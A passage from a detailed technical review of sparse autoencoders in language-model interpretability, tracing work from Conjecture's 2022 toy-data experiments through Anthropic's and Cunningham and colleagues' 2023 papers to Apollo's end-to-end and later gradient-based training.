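**Agreement between dictionaries.** Autoencoders can learn many wrong dictionaries, but two that have both found the true features should have the same dictionary, apart from the order of its elements. The team calculated the MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones, using the smaller dictionary in place of the true features. If the smaller one is the right size, each of its elements should have a close match in the larger one, whose spare elements don't affect the score. If both are too large, the smaller one's spare elements have no counterparts, and the agreement falls. The team expected it to fall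 also when the smaller dictionary was too small, because its elements would be mixtures of features.

They reported that agreement peaked at the right settings, but said that a dictionary that is too small might learn only the most common features. All its elements would then have close matches in a larger dictionary, and agreement would be high at the wrong size. One reader thought this had happened, since the published plot seemed to peak at half the true number of features.

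All three methods rely on the artificial data resembling real activations. The team applied them to its language model but couldn't identify good settings, because the patterns differed too much from those in the artificial data.

### What the artificial data could not test

The data satisfied three of the five assumptions behind the method by construction. The features were directions, only a few were active at once, and there was a definite set of 512. The experiment therefore could not test these assumptions. It also could not test the assumption that researchers can study one layer at a time, because no earlier layer had produced the activations and no later layer would use them.

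The experiment could only partly check the remaining assumption, that reconstruction and sparsity are the right way to judge a dictionary. It showed that, with suitable settings, training for accurate and sparse reconstructions led to the true features on this data. The team and others they had spoken to had not been sure that it would. The experiment could not show whether small reconstruction errors matter to a network's output, because it did not involve a network.

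Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe artificial data of this kind as a lower-bound test. A method that fails when features are directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model, but passing is much weaker evidence that it will. One commenter suggested training autoencoders on data without many features, such as random points in a square, to see whether they find features anyway. This would be a stronger test of the idea that there is a true set of features. The authors said they would be curious to see the results.

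Other commenters questioned how closely the data resembled real activations. Steiner thought that twice as many features as dimensions was too few, and Lieberum agreed that the ratio was very favourable. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06. With five features active, the other four change the simple dot-product estimate of the fifth by about 0.07, compared with an average feature strength of 0.5. Features in the triangle interfere far more. The authors replied that they had not considered how strongly features interfere. They said that real networks clearly have strong interference, and that this probably explained much of the difference between their artificial and real data.

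Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, asked why all the features had the same range of strengths, which there is no reason to expect in a network. The authors conceded that they had no principled reason for it and suggested making some features systematically weaker than others. Feature strength matters because an L1 penalty removes weak features first.

Greenblatt also asked why the team had invented a representation instead of training a network to produce one, as Elhage and colleagues had done. The team answered that features in those small trained networks spread roughly as far apart as possible, and that random directions in 256 dimensions do nearly the same without training. Greenblatt suggested going further by training a network to compute with features in superposition, then trying to recover the features it used. The team liked this as a middle ground between artificial data and a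 language model. After these exchanges, they said they were less confident in their way of generating data.

### Replication and harder data

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the experiment in January and February 2023 with stronger superposition. In their slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, the data have 512 features in 64 dimensions, a ratio of eight to one, and the feature frequencies follow a power law instead of an exponential decay. They marked the method based on flat regions of the loss as deprecated and listed still higher ratios of features to dimensions as a next step.

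Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers had to rebuild the experiment from the description. Logan Riggs and a collaborator did this in June 2023 and published their code. They reproduced the plots of feature recovery, dead units and agreement between dictionaries. Two weeks later, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* extended the work to small language models. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also replicated the experiment on artificial data.

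The basic result is therefore solid, but it doesn't extend to all data of this kind. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) name the 2022 experiment among earlier tests that made recovery easier by using only about twice as many features as dimensions. Their own data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, which makes the interference with a feature roughly half as large as the feature itself. They tested four newer kinds of autoencoder and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active elements.

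One of the four kinds of autoencoder, TopK, has no L1 penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients on each input. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three kinds recovered almost none. With very unequal frequencies, which are more realistic, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The original L1 autoencoder was not among the four, so these results don't show how it would have done.

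Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included an L1 autoencoder in their benchmark. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and some of these features can occur only together with a broader one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They recommend dictionaries of only 4,096 elements, because a real language model probably has more features than any dictionary can hold. None of the five kinds of autoencoder they tested got a perfect score.

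Both papers also suggest that reconstruction is an unreliable guide to whether an autoencoder has found the true features. In Korznikov and colleagues' test with equally common features, the three kinds of autoencoder that recovered almost none of the features still accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, the kind whose elements best matched the true features reconstructed the activations comparatively poorly.

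## What the sparse autoencoder found in language models

Conjecture's first attempt on a language model used the six-layer, 31-million-parameter transformer described earlier, which the team had trained on Wikipedia text. Conjecture trained the autoencoders to reproduce the activations of the transformer's MLP neurons. Its report focused on the second layer, which was roughly representative of the others.

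### The 31-million-parameter model

The team looked for the three signs it had developed with artificial data: dead units, flat regions of the loss, and agreement between dictionaries.

With artificial data, units began to die once the dictionary had more elements than there were true features. In the language model no units died, even with a dictionary of 102,400 elements. Taken at face value, this meant the layer had more than 102,400 features. The team divided this by the 256 dimensions of the residual stream and got over 400 features per dimension. The autoencoder was trained on the MLP's 1,024 neurons, which gives 100 per dimension, but even that is far more than the two per dimension in the artificial data. The team warned readers to be very sceptical of the result. The dictionaries might already have been large enough, and something else, such as noise in the activations, might have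 kept the extra units alive.

The other two signs were no clearer. The combined loss fell sharply at about 1,024 elements and was flat around 32,000, but it had no peak that would indicate the right dictionary size. The similarity between each dictionary and the larger ones never exceeded about 0.4, whereas two dictionaries that had both found the true features should score close to 1. Random directions in a space of this size would score only about 0.14, so the dictionaries had something in common. Some of that similarity may arise only because MLP activations are mostly positive, which makes any two dictionaries more similar.

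The team listed seven possible reasons for the mismatch. The autoencoders might have been too small or not trained for long enough. The artificial data had no background noise and too little superposition, its features could have negative entries, and its feature frequencies and correlations might have been unrealistic. Finally, language models might have no consistent true features, and a feature might be better described as a spread of directions than as a single one. The team suggested imitating this by slightly varying the direction of each artificial feature from one example to the next. It also proposed training a transformer on a simple algorithmic task, which should need fewer features than natural language.

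### The worry about cost

An autoencoder with 102,400 elements for this one layer has about 210 million parameters, nearly seven times as many as the language model itself. The team worried that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training them, and researchers might want to repeat the extraction many times during training.

The team thought that if the method proved too expensive, it might be better to build models without superposition. Anthropic tried this and gave up. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem using a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off. Suppose there are four equally common features, which occur one at a time and each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time. Otherwise,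 three tokens are equally likely, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though there is no superposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI have since tried a different restriction. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they set most of a model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

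Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure of over 100,000 features. Many people read too much into it despite the warnings, and he thought the team should have left out either the number or all the language model results. He called those results underwhelming and strongly suspected that the autoencoders were undertrained.

### A much smaller model

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again in early 2023 and published a short update in April. Their new language model still had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 entries and each MLP had 64 neurons. They trained autoencoders on the third layer and compared the results with their new artificial data, which also had 64 dimensions.

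This time the plots for the language model and the artificial data were much more similar. Very tentatively, the team estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron. From a labelled sample, it estimated that about 600 of them had a single, easily described meaning. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to Greek letters. Sharkey and colleagues marked six of the 31 elements in a random sample as polysemantic or possibly so. Another element in the sample, which they did not mark, responded to both "rational" and "terrorist".

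The team now thought that severe undertraining had caused the earlier mismatch. If so, the lack of dead units in the larger model was weak evidence for 100,000 features, because many units might have died with longer training. But the team had changed the size of the language model and the artificial data at the same time, so the update doesn't isolate the cause. A model with 64 neurons per layer may also have fewer features.

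### How the method left Conjecture

Logan Riggs and a collaborator published their open version of the experiment in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, which says that all three researchers had left Conjecture by June 2023. The two planned to move on to small transformers, then larger models, and to test whether the directions were easier to interpret than neurons.

Their second post, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, covers a six-layer model with 128 neurons in each MLP. It gives the full distribution of similarities between dictionaries, which Lieberum had asked Conjecture for. The similarities fell into two groups. In a dictionary of 512 elements, most had a nearly identical counterpart in a larger dictionary. In a dictionary of 2,048, most had no counterpart and scored about the same as random directions would, but the number with a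 close match was higher than in the 512-element dictionary. Autoencoders can therefore find a sizeable set of features consistently even when the average similarity is like Conjecture's 0.4.

In the replication, the group also corrected the error in the penalty by no longer dividing it by the number of dictionary elements. The same penalty strength then worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes. The evidence on undertraining was mixed. Agreement between dictionaries rose with more training, but so slowly that it wasn't clear whether the larger dictionaries would ever converge.

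The group organised its work openly on a discussion thread at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, and asked readers for a few thousand dollars to pay for automated tests of interpretability. The collaboration led to the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, supervised the project and was one of the paper's five authors.

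### Interpretability scores on Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two public language models with 6 and 24 layers. They mostly trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, which has 512 entries in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger one. They used the same matrix to detect features and reconstruct activations, which halved the memory needed.

To score thousands of dictionary elements, they used a method that OpenAI had developed for neurons:

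1. Give GPT-4 five passages of text that strongly activate the element, and ask it to describe what the element responds to.
2. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ask it to predict the element's activation on each token of ten other passages. Half of these activate the element strongly and half are random.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

For example, GPT-4 described one element as responding to the letter "W" and words beginning with it, and this description scored 0.55. A description of another element, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11 and so was useless for prediction.

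On average, the dictionary elements scored much higher than individual entries of the residual stream, random directions and the directions from principal component analysis. They also beat independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data are far from normally distributed. The advantage shrank in later layers. Independent component analysis did about as well by the fifth of the six layers, and in the last layer the autoencoder did little better than any of the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that features in later layers might be more complex, or easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given.

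High interpretability scores don't show that an autoencoder has found the right number of features. Dictionaries with fewer elements than the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The curve of accuracy against sparsity also had no bend that would mark a natural stopping point. Cunningham and colleagues took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts, but said confirming it would take many more experiments.

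### A causal test on indirect objects

A description can fit an element well even if the network never uses that element. Cunningham and colleagues therefore changed dictionary elements inside the network and measured the effect on its output. They used a known task, indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete text such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with the correct name, "Bob".

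The test used pairs of sentences that differed in one name. In the second sentence of this pair, "Vanessa" replaces "Bob". The team ran the model on the "Vanessa" sentence and recorded the coefficient of every dictionary element at one layer. It then ran the model on the "Bob" sentence and changed the residual stream **x** at each position:

**x′** = **x** + Σⱼ (*c̄*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ) **f**ⱼ

Here **f**ⱼ is a dictionary element, and *c*ⱼ and *c̄*ⱼ are its coefficients in the "Bob" and "Vanessa" sentences, respectively. The sum covers only the elements that the team chose to change. If those elements encode the name, changing them should make the model's output match its output for the "Vanessa" sentence. The team measured the difference between these two outputs using KL divergence.

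In the twelfth layer of Pythia-410M, changing a few dictionary elements brought the output as close to the target as changing more principal components did, and with smaller edits. An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity seems to matter. But sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so even changing all their elements left the output further from the target.

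The autoencoder's reconstructions also lost information that the network needed. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, meaning it became as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. The method worked even less well on MLP activations. In a dictionary with twice as many elements as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the elements were active enough to score.

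Training an autoencoder took less than an hour on a single graphics processor and far less computing power than training the original language model. But these dictionaries had at most a few times as many elements as the residual stream had dimensions. Training would take much more computing power if a model needed hundreds of elements per dimension, as the 2022 result had suggested.

### Anthropic's parallel work

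Anthropic came to sparse autoencoders partly independently. Its 2022 work on superposition had already proposed dictionary learning as a way to extract features, and its researchers were training autoencoders for sparse coding by the time Conjecture published. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic commented on Conjecture's report before it came out. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the team thanked Sharkey and his colleagues for their comments and used their MMCS measure.

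At that point Anthropic was still undecided about the method, because autoencoders were more sensitive to their settings than other ways of learning a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues eventually chose autoencoders because they can handle very large data sets and are about as powerful as a layer of the network itself. A stronger method might recover features that the network cannot use.

Both groups drew on earlier work. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Bruno Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a transformer, and others trained sparse autoencoders on word vectors before that. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was trying several approaches at once. When a reader later described Conjecture's report as a reproduction of Anthropic's results, Sharkey pointed out that the timing ruled this out.

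Anthropic's paper came out in October 2023, shortly after Cunningham and colleagues'. It studies a simpler model in more depth, with far more training data for the autoencoder:

| | Conjecture, 2022 | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the language model | 6 | 6 and 24 | 1 |
| Main activations studied | MLP | Residual stream | MLP |
| Entries per activation | 1,024 | 512 and 1,024 | 512 |
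| Activations used for training | About 15 million | 5–50 million | 8 billion |

*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by one of Cunningham's co-authors, notes that Anthropic's method also differed in resetting dead units during training so that they could learn something new. Bricken and colleagues found that more training data made features sharper and easier to interpret, which fits Sharkey's suspicion that Conjecture's autoencoders were undertrained.

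Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 elements. One author rated elements and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale where scores above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for the elements and 0 for the neurons. One element responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the element was active. When the team subtracted this element from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held it at a high value, the model wrote in Arabic script after a list of numbers.

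Replacing the MLP's activations with the reconstruction kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, kept 94.5%. The team warned against reading too much into these percentages because each further gain may require many more features than the last.

They also tested whether the autoencoder was only picking up patterns in the text. When they shuffled the model's weights and trained a new autoencoder, they could interpret elements that responded to a single token but not most of the others. When they trained a second language model from a different random start, its autoencoder found many of the same features. The median correlation between an element and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

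Bricken and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had more specific elements, and called this feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 elements, only one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did: one mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The team had not known that the model distinguished these strings from other base64.

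Feature splitting may explain part of the poor agreement between Conjecture's dictionaries, because a broad element in a small dictionary need not have an exact match in a larger one. It also makes the true features harder to identify. Bricken and colleagues suggested that there might be an ideal set of features, which small dictionaries summarise, but also that a "correct number of features" might not exist. The network might represent some properties as continuous families of directions, which an autoencoder could divide indefinitely.

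Like Conjecture, Anthropic's researchers worried about how much compute the method would need. An autoencoder with 100 elements per neuron, for an MLP with 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. Anthropic nonetheless scaled the method up within a year. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Cunningham, who had joined Anthropic by then, was a co-author.

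In 2026 sparse autoencoders are a standard interpretability tool, and researchers are still developing and benchmarking them. Researchers still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders find the features that a network really uses, partly because of results such as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025).

### Sharkey's review of the 2022 post

After both 2023 papers came out, Sharkey reviewed Conjecture's original post. He guessed it had saved Anthropic's line of research between 0.1 and 4 months. He also thought the two papers partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing rough results quickly, which some people had criticised. But he listed four problems that sparse autoencoders left open, and said he and his collaborators were working on all of them.

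One problem was shrinkage, the L1 penalty's tendency to make coefficients too small. Sharkey's group at MATS worked on this in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, as did Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind with their gated autoencoders. Sharkey's group also found that the amount of shrinkage in Pythia-70M depended on how often a feature occurred, whereas the simple theory predicts that it doesn't.

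Attention was another problem. Anthropic had trained small transformers on sequences containing patterns of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C". When there were more incompatible patterns than attention heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. Riggs trained an autoencoder on the attention block's output to the residual stream, but this doesn't explain how the heads jointly determine where to attend. *Gated Attention Blocks*, a post from April 2024, reported preliminary progress on separating these overlapping patterns.

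Sparse autoencoders also did not automatically show how features interact. Cunningham and colleagues could trace some connections by removing features in one layer and watching which features weakened in the next. This linked a feature that predicts closing brackets to earlier features for things like dates and acronyms. But when they tried to read the connections between two layers directly from the MLP's weights, they found nothing meaningful. Anthropic addressed the problem in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders, which learn to reproduce what the MLPs compute instead of a single layer's activations. Goodfire researchers trained them on GPT-2 small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* to see whether they would recover a mechanism that was already well understood.

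Sharkey thought that sparse autoencoders probably didn't learn the features that mattered most to the network. They find directions that are easy to separate in the activations, and these may be finer-grained than the distinctions the network uses. Cunningham and colleagues had already suggested fixing this by training the autoencoder to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Apollo Research tried this next.

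## Apollo's end-to-end training of sparse autoencoders

Apollo's researchers thought that sparse autoencoders missed important features because they minimised the wrong error. Squared error depends only on how far a reconstruction is from the original activation. Leaving out a direction along which activations vary a lot therefore produces a large error, even if the network never uses that direction, while leaving out one along which they vary little adds almost no error, even if it determines the network's output.

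For example, suppose activations vary independently along two perpendicular directions. Values along the first are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and have no effect on the output. Values along the second are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and determine which of two next tokens is more likely. Above 0.5, the network gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and below 0.5 these are reversed. An autoencoder with a single dictionary element can reproduce the values along only one of these directions. Its best approximation for the other is a constant equal to the average value.

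| Direction kept | Average squared error | Average KL divergence of the output |
|---|---|---|
| First (0 to 10, no effect) | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Second (0 to 1, decides the output) | 8.33 | 0 |

If we ignore the sparsity penalty, an autoencoder that minimises squared error will keep the first direction, because doing so makes its error a hundred times smaller. The network will then make the same prediction on every input, which will be the opposite of its original prediction for half of them.

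In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. Activations before layer 10 vary the most along this direction, mainly because the first token of every text has a very large activation along it. When they replaced the activation's component in this direction with the component from an unrelated text at all other positions, the KL divergence from the original output was only 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 directions they tested. An ordinary autoencoder still reproduced the direction faithfully, and its dictionary had a cluster of 593 elements that pointed partly away from it.

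It is less clear how often size is a poor guide to effect. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) made random changes to the MLP outputs of language models and found only a weak correlation between the size of a change and its effect on the model's predictions. The effect could differ by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction of the change. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) found size to be a much better guide in 303 experiments that each switched off one active dictionary element in Pythia-410M. The rank correlation between the element's activation and the change in the output was 0.896. It was 0.997 for a measure that also accounted for the output's sensitivity to each direction.

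### The problem's place in the Sparsify agenda

Sharkey had already listed this problem among the faults of sparse autoencoders. Sharkey (2024), in *Sparsify*, a research agenda published in April 2024, made it part of a larger plan with five objectives:

1. Improve sparse autoencoders.
2. Build "decompiled" versions of networks that compute directly with features.
3. Group the interactions between features into larger circuits.
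4. Automate the description of what each part does.
5. Use the results for applications such as safety evaluations.

The problem was first in a list of autoencoder "pathologies" under the first objective, and Sharkey thought researchers had to solve it before they could be confident in their descriptions of a network. The second objective depended on the solution. Researchers would train the new kind of autoencoder at every layer, then train further networks to compute each layer's features from the previous layer's features.

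Sharkey judged interpretability methods by how accurate and how short their descriptions were. An autoencoder does badly on both counts if it uses elements to represent variation that the network doesn't use. Some readers of the agenda doubted that autoencoders gave short descriptions, because they replace a layer's activations with a larger number of features and also lose accuracy. One reader pointed out that, with enough elements, each input could have its own. Sharkey answered that the description should be of the network's behaviour on a whole dataset. That description would grow with the dataset if each input had its own element, but it stays short when the same features recur in new combinations.

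### The three losses

Sharkey proposed the new training method and designed most of the experiments, and Braun led the analysis. Their co-authors were their colleague Goldowsky-Dill and Jordan Taylor, of MATS and the University of Queensland. The method, end-to-end training, has five steps:

1. Run the language model on a text, and record the activation **a** at one layer and the output probabilities **y**.
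2. Use the autoencoder to turn **a** into a list of coefficients **c** and then into a reconstruction **â**.
3. Put **â** in the place of **a** and run the rest of the model, which gives new output probabilities **ŷ**.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the two outputs and add the L1 penalty.
5. Adjust the autoencoder to reduce this total, without changing the language model.

Tamkin and colleagues had trained similar dictionaries end to end in 2023, but they also had to train the language model's parameters to get adequate performance.

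The team compared three kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE). A local SAE is the ordinary kind, which learns to reproduce the activations of one layer. An end-to-end SAE minimises the loss just described. The third kind, which we can call a downstream SAE, minimises that loss and also learns to reproduce the activations of later layers.

| Kind | Loss |
|---|---|
| Local | ‖**a** − **â**‖² + *φ*‖**c**‖₁ |
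| End-to-end | KL(**ŷ**, **y**) + *φ*‖**c**‖₁ |
| Downstream | KL(**ŷ**, **y**) + *φ*‖**c**‖₁ + *β*/(*L* − *l*) · Σₖ ‖**â**ₖ − **a**ₖ‖² |

Here *φ* is the strength of the sparsity penalty divided by the number of entries in the activation, instead of by the number of dictionary elements as in 2022. In the last row, *l* is the autoencoder's layer, *L* is the number of layers in the model, and the sum runs over layers *k* from *l* + 1 to *L* − 1. **a**ₖ is the original activation at layer *k*, **â**ₖ is the activation there when the model runs on the reconstruction, and *β* weights the errors at these later layers.

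The extra term addresses a weakness of the end-to-end loss. Different activations can lead to the same output, so an autoencoder might match the output by making the model compute it in a way it normally doesn't. For example, a network's next layer might have two neurons, ReLU(*p*) and ReLU(*q*), whose sum is the output. On real inputs *q* is always 0, so only the first neuron contributes. If an autoencoder turns the activation (1, 0) into (0, 1), the output is still 1 and the KL divergence is zero, but the output now comes from the second neuron. The downstream loss would penalise this because the two neurons' values have also changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a squared error of 2.

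The downstream loss has no error term for the autoencoder's own layer, so the autoencoder has some freedom to drop directions that don't matter. However, Braun and colleagues acknowledged that the later-layer terms may also encourage it to learn less important features. One reason to expect this is that the residual stream carries a direction forward even if no layer uses it.

### Fewer elements for the same performance

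The main experiments used GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The team trained SAEs on the residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero, using 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens for each SAE. Each dictionary started with 46,080 elements, 60 times the number of dimensions.

To measure how much performance an SAE preserved, they inserted its reconstructions and calculated the rise in the model's cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It was 3.139 for the original model. They also counted the elements that were still in use, meaning that they activated at least once in 500,000 tokens. In each layer, they picked out three SAEs that raised the loss by similar amounts:

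| Layer | Kind | L0 | Elements in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | Downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
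| 10 | Downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

To match the performance of local SAEs, end-to-end and downstream SAEs needed fewer than half as many active elements. In the table, the downstream SAE in layer 6 used slightly more than half as many, but it also raised the loss less than the local one. With equal numbers of active elements (L0) in layer 6, both new kinds raised the loss less than 45% as much as local SAEs did. Results were similar in TinyStories-1M, a model with a million parameters trained on simple children's stories, although most runs there included only local and end-to-end SAEs.

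The team chose training settings to suit local SAEs, and found no noticeable improvement when it gave them a larger dictionary or twice as much training data. However, it measured success by the rise in loss, which favoured the end-to-end SAEs because they are trained to minimise something very close to it. Braun and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that a good explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to train for this directly. The result does at least show that many of the active elements in local SAEs represent things that hardly affect the output.

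The reduction in dictionary size is harder to interpret because the number of elements in use partly depends on how the team trained the SAEs. For all three kinds of SAE, a higher learning rate reduced this number with little drop in performance.

To check that the new features were still understandable, the team scored about 200 elements from each dictionary, using an automated method much like that of Cunningham and colleagues. Downstream and local SAEs with similar L0 had almost the same average scores. Among SAEs with similar performance, the downstream ones scored higher by 0.08 in layer 2 and 0.10 in layer 6, with no significant difference in layer 10. In Olmo and colleagues' later study, three people rated elements without knowing which method had produced them, and their ratings were slightly lower for end-to-end SAEs than for ordinary TopK ones.

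Elements in the local dictionaries pointed in more similar directions, which suggests more feature splitting. In layer 6, the average cosine similarity between an element and its nearest neighbour was 0.04 higher in the local SAE than in the downstream one, and 0.17 higher than in the end-to-end one. The local SAE had separate elements for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the downstream SAE's elements responded to "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts. But the downstream SAE seemed to have many more elements than the local one for the marker that separates documents.

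End-to-end training is slower than local training because each step runs the rest of the language model and then backpropagates through it. On one GPU, a local SAE for layer 2 took 3 hours 45 minutes to train, and an end-to-end one took 12 hours 24 minutes. For layer 10, where little of the model remains to run, the times were 5 hours 19 minutes and 10 hours 12 minutes. Downstream SAEs took only a few minutes longer than end-to-end ones.

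### Whether the model still computes its output in the same way

The end-to-end SAEs seemed to make GPT-2 compute its output differently. When the team inserted the SAEs' reconstructions, the activations in every later layer were much further from the originals than with local SAEs, even though the final outputs were about equally good. With downstream SAEs, the later activations differed from the originals by almost the same amount as with local SAEs.

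Part of the difference is simply length. Because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream, an activation that is too short can still produce nearly the right output. In layer 6, excluding the first token, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 56% for the downstream SAE and 92% for the local SAE. When Braun and colleagues corrected for length, the match in later layers improved greatly, but the end-to-end SAE's was still the worst of the three. Its reconstructions also pointed in noticeably different directions from the originals.

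A second sign is that two end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds, which change both the starting weights and the order of the data, learned quite different dictionaries. Two local SAEs learned similar dictionaries, and so did two downstream SAEs. Many sets of directions seem to produce the right output, and the end-to-end loss does not favor the set that the model uses. One reader suggested that the elements might still respond to the same inputs and differ only in the directions they write, but later checked and found that the inputs that activated the elements were also less similar between end-to-end SAEs.

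Local SAEs also agree with each other only partly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 elements on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared with every seed they compared. They found that SAEs with an L1 penalty, like Apollo's, were more consistent than TopK SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that recur carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction.

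In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), Daniel Lee of Harvard Medical School and Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo tested the claim of functional importance more directly. If end-to-end training finds the directions that matter most to the model, moving an activation along one of them should change the output more than moving it along a local SAE's direction. Lee and Heimersheim compared Apollo's three kinds of SAE in layer 6, choosing ones with an L0 of about 30. They picked elements that were not active in the text, added their directions to the activations at increasing lengths, and measured the KL divergence of the output over about two million tokens.

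The end-to-end directions had the least effect of the three. Local directions had more effect than downstream ones at short lengths, but the gap narrowed as length increased. Lee and Heimersheim suggested that end-to-end directions are spread more evenly through the space, like random directions, and GPT-2 is less sensitive to random directions than to ones typical of its activations. They also warned that comparing SAEs with the same L0 might be unfair, because end-to-end and downstream SAEs preserve more performance at that L0.

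This result counts against the idea that end-to-end training picks out the directions to which the model is most sensitive. It doesn't contradict the finding that end-to-end SAEs need fewer elements, because Braun and colleagues called a feature functionally important if it helps to explain the model's behaviour on text like its training data, whereas Lee and Heimersheim added features to texts in which they were absent.

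### Gradient SAEs

Olmo and colleagues, at Brigham Young University, found a way to take the output into account while still training on squared error. Where a TopK SAE selects its *k* elements by coefficient alone, their gradient SAE selects the ones with the highest values of

*z*ᵢ + *γ* *z*ᵢ |**d**ᵢ · **g**|

Here *z*ᵢ is the coefficient of element *i* before the selection and **d**ᵢ is its direction. The gradient **g** describes how the language model's loss changes when the activation changes slightly, so *z*ᵢ|**d**ᵢ · **g**| estimates how much the loss would change if that coefficient were set to zero. The constant *γ* was 100,000 in the experiments.

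Suppose one element has a coefficient of 5 and no effect on the loss, while another has a coefficient of 0.5 and changes the loss by 0.001 per unit. TopK ranks the first higher. The gradient SAE gives the first a score of 5 and the second a score of 0.5 + 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 50.5, so it ranks the second higher. Training therefore pushes the dictionary to rely on elements that affect the output.

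In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs raised the model's loss slightly less than TopK SAEs did at the same L0. With 32 active elements, 34% of their dictionary elements were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. The largest difference was in steering, where a researcher adds an element's direction to the activation to change what the model writes. On average, gradient SAE directions raised the probability of the tokens they pointed towards over five times as much as TopK directions did. Human raters found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

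One drawback is that the method needs a gradient every time someone uses the SAE, not only in training. Olmo and colleagues also noted that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If small changes to an activation barely affect the output but larger ones affect it strongly, the gradient will underestimate a feature's importance.

### Correcting a local SAE afterwards

Apollo's team had suggested starting downstream training from local SAEs to save time. Two groups showed in 2025 that a short correction at the end of local training can achieve much of what end-to-end training does.

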